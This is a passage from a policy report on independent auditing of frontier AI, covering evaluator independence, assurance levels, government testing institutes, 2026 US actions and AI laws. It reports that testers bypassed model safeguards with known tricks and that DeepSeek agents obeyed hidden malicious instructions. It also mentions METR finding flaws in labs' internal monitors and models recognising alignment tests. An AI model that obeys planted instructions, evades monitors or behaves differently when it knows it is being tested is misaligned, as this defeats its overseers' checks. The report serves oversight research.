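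Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on an index of several pollutants. If plants' pollution levels were normally distributed, this would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the results can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment or repeat measurements. But unlike the evidence on credit ratings, the experiment provides a randomised comparison of how auditors behave when their clients hire them and when they don't. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

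### Could the same design work for AI?

Gujarat's plants had to accept an auditor, and the regulator could punish them for what the auditor found. A voluntary scheme for AI would need a similar commitment, because a developer that could withdraw after learning which evaluator it had been assigned would still have some choice of evaluator. The developer would also have to give every evaluator in the pool the same access, or it could penalise a strict one by giving it less.

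The central pool would help less with an evaluator such as METR, which already takes no fees from developers. Random assignment would matter more for METR, because a harsh report would no longer reduce its chance of another invitation. The pool would also need to cover computing, since developers could otherwise still reward good relations with free credits. Random assignment would not stop individual evaluators from hoping for a job at the company.

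Gujarat had many plants and qualified auditors, while frontier AI has only a handful of companies and each kind of test needs specialists. A biologist can't replace someone who tests for hacking, so a scheme would have to choose evaluators at random within each field. If only two organisations can test for biological risks, choosing between them at random still takes the decision away from the developer, but two may be too few to take on all the work, and either may have a conflict of interest.

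Repeat checks would also be harder for AI models. An engineer can return to a chimney with the same instruments, but an AI developer may change its model within days, so the developer would have to preserve the exact version the first evaluator tested, along with its tools and settings. Whoever repeated the work would need the skill to do it, and might well come from a competing evaluator.

Since each evaluator would produce few reports, the inspectors would have to check a larger share of them. If they check 20% of reports at random and always recognise a false one, an auditor who files five false reports has a 67% chance of being caught at least once. An evaluator who files two false reports has a 36% chance. To raise this to 67%, inspectors would have to check about 43% of reports.

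Cost is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that continuous audits at their highest levels would cost several million dollars a year per company. At $5 million each, a pool for six developers would need $30 million a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money could come from an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or insurers. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* uses as a model the German TÜV, inspection bodies that began in the 1860s when owners of steam boilers joined together to have their boilers checked.

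Insurers would have the strongest reason to want an accurate report, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, some insurers don't cover harm from AI at all, so they have no reason to pay for an audit of it. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one method of payment, because they found little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

### How an evaluator can earn trust

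Until someone other than the developer assigns and pays evaluators, readers have to judge each evaluator by its work, starting with what it tried to find out. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents. A test of what an ordinary customer might do by accident can't establish what a skilled attacker might do.

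Other researchers should also be able to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to reproduce the result. They also suggest that auditors register their questions and success criteria in advance, so that neither can be changed after the results are in. Publishing every detail of a test for dangerous abilities isn't always wise, because the details could help someone reproduce those abilities. The UK AI Security Institute says that how much evaluators should share is still an open question. When a test's details are kept confidential, a second evaluator with access to them could check the work instead.

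A record of unfavourable findings is good evidence of independence, particularly if the developer would have preferred to keep them private. METR found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, and in October METR and Redwood Research jointly tested OpenAI's and found others. A developer that invites people to attack its monitors expects them to find flaws, so these reports do the companies less damage than a finding that a model was unsafe to release. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from another report, which was probably less welcome to Anthropic than the findings about its monitoring.

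Evaluators also have to protect what developers show them. No sensitive information appears to have leaked in the March theft, which began when a researcher put a poorly secured application on a personal server. In May, while METR was under a separate attack, an independent researcher found a flaw in its public website for viewing test transcripts. The site's database contained some sensitive model data by mistake. METR found no sign that the attackers had reached the database, but it hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems. A leak would harm other evaluators too, because developers could cite it to justify giving them all less access.

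### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, the standard that several evaluators have adopted, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster and others wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, which published it in December 2025. It covers four main areas:

- **Access:** evaluators can at least put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally see its internal workings.
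- **Resources:** they have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to do the work thoroughly.
- **Control of the analysis:** they decide the scope, methods and measures of success, and how to present the results.
- **Openness:** they explain their methods and disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

Under AEF-1, an evaluator's payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the evaluator may still hope that such a report will lead to another contract. AEF-1 makes this financial dependence easier to see but doesn't remove it.

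The evaluators also wrote the standard. According to METR's *Careers* page, METR contributed to it, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio are founding members of the Forum. People who do this work know how a developer can weaken a test, so it makes sense for them to write the first version. But they have an interest in rules that they can meet and newcomers can't.

### Four levels of assurance

An evaluation can meet AEF-1 and still support only a modest conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels describe the strength of the evidence, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence, at AAL-3, that a company's safeguards are poor.

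| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents; the company's own statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Practices that differ from the documents; deliberate concealment |
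| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; logs; safety documents; interviews with staff | Negligence; selective use of favourable results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
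| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on what the company tells it. Brundage and colleagues say METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks was among the first examples of an audit at this level. At AAL-2, auditors reproduce a sample of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers receive, and interview staff to learn whether decisions follow the written policy. An AAL-2 auditor might conclude, for example, that the company had followed its own release rules for one model.

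AAL-3 auditors follow major decisions as they happen and can account for the company's computing power, which makes a large training run hard to hide. AAL-4 is for situations where the company may be trying hard to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China. Several teams would inspect the company independently, probably with government involvement.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but hoped investment might make both possible in 2027.

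The independence rules also tighten with each level. An AAL-1 auditor makes standard conflict-of-interest disclosures, an AAL-2 auditor has to limit its dependence on any one client, and an AAL-3 auditor can't take payment from the company it audits. Stricter rules at AAL-1 would make the cheapest audits harder to arrange. But AAL-1 auditors also rely most on the company's statements, so readers have to trust a less independent auditor to judge less reliable evidence.

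### Who controls the equipment

Even an evaluator with full control over its questions may need someone else to run the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power covers who designs the test and who controls the computing, data, funding and models it needs. Access means the terms on which evaluators can use those resources. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the model. Independence is whether evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and continue without anyone else's approval.

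The researchers applied PAAI to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025. African evaluators who designed a test but did not control the resources had partial independence at most. AfroBench, for example, tested models in 64 African languages but relied on temporary credits from two providers. In the only two projects that reached high independence, the evaluators controlled both the design and the resources. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to study speech recognition, and SAfriSenti in South Africa ran on its university's hardware and some rented computing.

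High independence doesn't always require expensive equipment. Sunbird's study needed only about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips. A European study of fetal ultrasound ran on just one consumer graphics card, but the African hospitals that supplied the scans did not design the test or analyse the results.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their main finding follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical result. The cases still show where control was missing, and more free credits on the same terms would not have provided it.

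In each of three joint exercises by government AI institutes, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. In the third, in July 2025, Kenya's institute created new tests for fraud and phishing, but the published reports don't record it running any model. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could check the Kiswahili answers, but Kenya did not control the scoring tools. Canada didn't run models either, according to the reports, so low national income can't fully explain Kenya's role. Either country may have chosen its role.

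Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. By that reasoning, METR's $71 million gives it considerable control over its staff and computing. It has much less control over tests of unreleased models, which it can't repeat once a developer ends its access.

### A few evaluators as new gatekeepers

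At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Apollo's team of six at OpenAI would have been at least 30% of that staff. One long assignment can therefore leave a small evaluator with little capacity for other companies.

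METR is now involved in a large share of outside evaluation. It has assessed the leading American developers and helped write the standard for evaluators. It also works inside two of those developers and advises the European AI Office. Its staff page now lists Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood Research's chief scientist during the Hugging Face investigation.

METR has influence because others adopt its choices, but unlike a developer, it can't bar other evaluators from a company or stop them from publishing. If METR underestimates or omits a danger, the same gap could appear in several companies' evaluations and in the advice that governments receive. A developer can also treat METR's approval as enough and decline to invite other evaluators.

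More evaluators would reduce this risk. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that cybersecurity and audit firms already have much of the expertise, but that no system requires and rewards independent evaluation. They support a bill that would license such organisations. But evaluators competing for developers' invitations could become lenient, so a larger pool would help most if someone other than the developer chose from it.

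Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors and creating a separate body to inspect their work. Accreditation could help an unknown firm prove its competence, but it could also protect established evaluators from competition if they controlled the requirements. The inspecting body would therefore need to be independent of both developers and evaluators, and able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

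## Government testers and laws that require outside review

A body that could accredit evaluators and withdraw their accreditation would need legal powers. In 2023, Britain and the United States each took the more modest step of announcing a government institute that would test AI models itself. Both were called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

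### How the institutes get models

Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither needs developers' fees, but both rely on developers for access to unreleased models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that more companies joined this voluntary testing in May 2026. Developers also voluntarily give the British institute access before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

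The US government said the 2024 agreements would provide a basis for joint research and for advising the companies on how to make their models safer. It did not say whether a company could delay or edit a report.

The institutes did publish an unflattering result that autumn. Before Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, they jointly tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to break its safeguards. Both could usually get around the safeguards they tested, often using only publicly known tricks. Their report came out in November, about four weeks after the model, so people deciding whether to use the model in its first month didn't have the findings. The institutes warned readers not to treat the report as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

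Neither institute can stop a release, since the British institute is not a regulator and CAISI has no power of its own to block a model. The British institute doesn't test every model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that it tests a range of models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. The institute has been fairly open about what goes wrong in its tests. In October it published an account of a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

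### Tests that need no invitation

CAISI can test many Chinese models without their developers' permission because the weights are public. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI found that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In one test, AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

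CAISI continued to evaluate Chinese models as they improved. It judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best American models, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

A figure such as "eight months" depends on how the testers combine many benchmarks into one score. For its report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI used item response theory, a method that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In the simplest version, a model with ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

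1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is a point better succeeds 73% of the time. Testers can express a gap in ability in months by finding when American models had the same score. The estimated gap can change with the choice of benchmarks, since a model may be close to the frontier in mathematics and far behind in hacking.

CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 on a simulated attack on a company's network that ends with data theft. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The later steps are harder, so these figures understate the American lead. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself once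 someone had directed it to and given it access to the network. Kimi K3 scored 32% in CAISI's test on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack on a software flaw.

A government tester may favour its own country's companies. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has an interest in selling American technology, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first DeepSeek evaluation as evidence that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The comparison can also be uneven, because testers run downloaded models without the filters that protect most American ones. The results are useful to a business that would use the models in those forms, but they are weaker evidence of which developer trained the safer model.

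Selective publication is probably a bigger problem than inaccurate measurement, and it is harder to correct. Other researchers can check a measurement by downloading the same weights and repeating the test, and a second government took part in the evaluation of Kimi K3, though it was a close US ally. But CAISI publishes detailed reports on Chinese models, while the results of tests on unreleased American models may stay between the developer and the government. If they do, readers will learn about more of the flaws in Chinese models, even if every published figure is accurate.

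### June 2026

American policy changed quickly after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a group led by the National Security Agency would work out the details. The law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out that the benchmarks for deciding which models to cover would be classified and might never become public. The order expressly barred its use to create a mandatory licence.

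Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Three days later the Commerce Department put export controls on both models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that the department lifted the controls on June 30. Public access returned the next day.

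The legal basis for the controls was weak. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and the department had previously said that potential access of this kind does not count as an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export rules are therefore a strained fit. The government could instead have put the models themselves on the list of controlled items. The Biden administration had planned a category for model weights, but the Trump administration cancelled that rule in May 2025.

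It is also unclear how much testing lay behind the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary system that acts only after release, and suggested that officials might be continuing a feud with Anthropic. The dispute began when the company tried to keep its models from being used for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government may still have had a real security concern, since Mythos was good at hacking by most accounts, but it gave outsiders little evidence to judge whether it did.

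The government next asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On June 26 the company released the model to only a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Sam Altman had planned an open launch and called the change bad news. The company said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

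### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single one does. He argues that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, that the government had still not revealed which models its framework covered, who could see the framework, or whether developers could share models with other governments.

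The Center is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but people with very different politics reached a similar conclusion. On the day of OpenAI's limited release, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had called the order an involuntary system of prior approval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor, in *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, that the administration seemed to be creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

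There is a fairly strong legal case against calling this a licence. A licence makes it unlawful to act without permission, and no American statute does this for AI models. The executive order cites no authority for mandatory approval, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it. But a developer has to weigh a lawsuit against the delay from complying. OpenAI lost less than two weeks, and a court case could have taken far longer. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*.

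Conner's two main examples also differ from each other. The government withdrew Anthropic's models after launch, which is more like a product recall, but it held back GPT-5.6 before a full launch and then approved it, which is much closer to licensing. The government is not known to have refused a release since July, and OpenAI launched Astra in September after submitting it for review.

"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6 and of the position of the few companies that could face the same treatment. Unlike applicants for an ordinary licence, however, these companies cannot read the criteria or appeal a refusal. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified and wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and judicial review.

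### Approval by a reviewer who doesn't publish

The administration finished its framework by early August and told invited companies that it would not publish the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some of the contents. The framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses the model. Officials from several parts of the government participate.

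Neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results or even reveal that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman disclosed Astra's review voluntarily and called it productive. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for key documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November the administration refused to hand them over, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

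There is good reason to keep some of this secret, since a published list of the attacks a model can carry out would help attackers. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* acknowledges this but argues that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its developer had connections in the White House.

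In the earlier example, a developer's pass meant a 0.625 probability that a model was safe, and an independent evaluator's pass raised it to 0.88. A government review as good as that evaluator's would also raise it to 0.88 for a reader who knew it was that good. If approval depended on political favour and had nothing to do with safety, the probability would stay at 0.625. If both kinds of review approve the same share of models, a reader who considers them equally likely should put the probability at about 0.75. The public's confidence would then rise by only about half as much as a good review would justify.

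METR can publish much of what it finds but can't stop a release, while the White House has stopped one without publishing its evidence. The government can protect people who know nothing about its tests, which no private evaluator can do. However, the public has to trust the government's judgement, as it already has to trust the developer's. A developer that needs approval may also make concessions unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could begin with reasonable requests and end by influencing what models may say.

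The US government has also tried to limit which other evaluators can see a model. In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

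The administration reversed the policy in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports. Until then, for at least a few weeks, the best-funded government tester in the world had needed permission from both a company and a foreign government. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But Narayan added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

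### What the laws require

Laws could make outside review less dependent on developers' goodwill. But two of the five regimes below don't require outside assessment, and in all five the developer picks the assessor if there is one.

| Regime and status | Who must be assessed | Who chooses the assessor | Guaranteed access | What is published | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, since 2025) | Signatories' models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Developer | Enough access, information and time to do the work | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Under the AI Act, the higher of 3% of worldwide turnover and €15 million |
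| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Nobody | Developer, if it uses one | None | Safety framework; transparency report, including the role of any outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Nobody | Developer, if it uses one | None | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (in force from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developer | – | Framework and transparency report, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
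| Federal FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Large developers yearly; very large ones continuously as well | Developer, from licensed organisations for the continuous review | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the review | Summary and redacted report | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk, but lets them do it internally. Developers that sign the Code of Practice also promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It is also excused if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone suitable. It must then allow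 for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer would struggle to use the first exception for a model with major new abilities, though the developer makes the initial judgement. The second exception may matter more while qualified evaluators are scarce. The Code also requires signatories to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to the model's chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what they find. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

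Since August 2026 the European Commission has had powers that neither CAISI nor the British institute has. It can demand access to a model for its own evaluation, appoint independent experts to carry it out, and restrict or withdraw a model if necessary. These powers are for investigating possible problems, so they don't guarantee an official test of each new model before release.

The duties common to all three state laws include publishing and following a safety framework, reporting on new models, and telling state officials about serious incidents (DLA Piper, 2026). Under all three, developers can satisfy the rules on outside evaluators by reporting how much they used them, even if they used none. Advocates pushed for compulsory audits in California and New York too, but legislators dropped them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*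 (2026).

From January 2028, large developers covered by the Illinois law must hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with their own safety framework. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The check is useful, but because each company writes its own framework, one with vague rules could pass more easily than one with demanding rules. That might make frameworks worse, unless regulators or customers objected.

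Illinois's penalties are small for the largest companies. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the law's revenue threshold, and 0.015% for one with revenue of $20 billion, which the EU could fine up to $600 million. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), so someone who suspects that an audit was a sham can complain but cannot sue under it.

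State laws also give employees some protection. Illinois adds to the duties on internal whistleblower reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that certain employees in California can sue an employer that punishes them for reporting a danger. The California law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an OpenAI employee who warned METR directly could not rely on it.

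### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill would go well beyond the state laws.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office explains the tiers. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The $50 million revenue threshold would cover well-funded companies whose sales are too low for the state laws to apply.

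A large developer would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, although federal regulations would set minimum requirements for its framework. A very large developer would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough and whether the developer followed its own rules. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which leaves a lot to judgement.

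The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill, addresses several problems that METR encountered in its voluntary work. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not read an unwelcome conclusion and then withdraw. The verifier would also have to describe any limits on its access. The developer could redact the public version to protect interests such as trade secrets and security, but every redaction would need a description and a reason. If an official thought a redaction was too broad, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could read the original and decide.

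The developer would still choose its verifier and presumably pay it, so a verifier might be lenient to keep a client. But under the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act, which gives verifiers a reason to find faults. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so the threat of losing its licence would have to be the main deterrent to leniency.

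The bill would also replace improvised action like the government's in June with a set procedure. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on a new finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons, and the developer could challenge them at a hearing and in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. A provisional order could have kept Anthropic's models off the market for as long as the 18 days they spent under export controls, but the company would have known the official reason and how to get the order lifted.

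The Commerce Department would still hold a great deal of power, because its secretary would appoint the official who licenses verifiers, receive the verifiers' warnings and decide whether to suspend a model. Legislators may also struggle to keep the audit provisions, since some in the industry objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

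The bill was still in committee in mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a wider package of AI bills could be ready for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress passed the bill by the end of 2026, large developers would have to hire their first auditors by the end of 2027. Verification would take longer, because the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier.

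The FRONTIER Act would also override the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, possibly before Illinois's first audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that, where federal rules leave Illinois's law in force, a state agency can accept compliance with equivalent or stricter federal rules in place of the state's own. If no federal law replaces it, Illinois's audit requirement will start in 2028. MultiState notes that this gave the field about a year and a half from the law's signing to train enough auditors.

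## When outside findings change how a model is judged

No American law yet requires an outside audit of a frontier developer, so the evidence on whether outside evaluation makes a difference comes from reviews that developers allowed and tests they couldn't prevent. An outside finding might change the model, the developer's written account of it, the decision to release it, what customers buy or what the public believes. It can change one of these without changing the others. For example, a developer could correct its report but release the same model.

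METR and Anthropic have left the fullest record because both repeatedly assessed how far AI had taken over the work of building better AI in 2026. Anthropic treats this as an early sign of danger because models that speed up their own development could advance faster than the company's ability to understand and control them.

### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had mostly become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

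METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the survey could not support the conclusion. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. The results would have been the same whether every employee put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five. Four then chose the lowest option, and one never directly answered the question. Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Following up only with people whose answers implied high risk can only move the result toward lower risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

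The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers, because one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR doubted that employees could judge AI's effect on their own work at all. The programmers in its 2025 experiment had believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

METR's broader objection was that the argument considered only full automation. AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress could then speed up enormously even though no model had replaced the researchers.

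METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because it had other evidence. It had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and customers had used the model for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. Months of use without such reports are decent evidence about a model that is already out, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release Opus 4.6.

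METR had reached a similar conclusion in a separate review in March, agreeing with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's alignment tests, which it thought might miss misbehaviour because the model could recognise them as tests. In that review too, METR said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use.

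### What Anthropic changed after the May review

METR sent Anthropic a list of objections on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two finished reviews on April 27. METR based one review on the report as Anthropic had written it and the other on the version it expected to see after corrections. It recommended that readers use the first.

Between the two reviews, METR withdrew one significant objection and one minor one in return for two changes it expected Anthropic to make: acknowledging the employee who had never answered, and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in the survey question. METR still objected to the survey's design and to the argument as a whole, so the corrections made Anthropic's account more accurate but did not make its case much stronger.

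METR also recommended a larger, more neutrally worded survey with an option such as "below 1%", and it wanted Anthropic to report leading indicators (measures that change before the models themselves improve). In September Anthropic published something of this kind, an index of how much of its AI research each level of automation covers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude "led" under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

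The index came four months after METR's recommendation, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had pressed Anthropic even before METR's May review to explain what it asked in its staff surveys and how long people spent answering. Anthropic also had its own motive, since it wanted to persuade other companies to publish similar figures.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists further changes, including an updated threshold for automated AI research and new rules on redactions and on how the reports are reviewed. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a model can now meet the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet it without any such model if the following conditions hold:

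- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline rate.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

This second route addresses METR's broader objection because it counts acceleration that happens while people are still in charge. The idea did not originate with METR, since Anthropic's October 2024 policy already had a threshold for compressing two years of progress into one.

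The same uncertainty applies to a smaller change. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR had raised this possibility in March, but Apollo had already done so in 2025.

### Just under a factor of two

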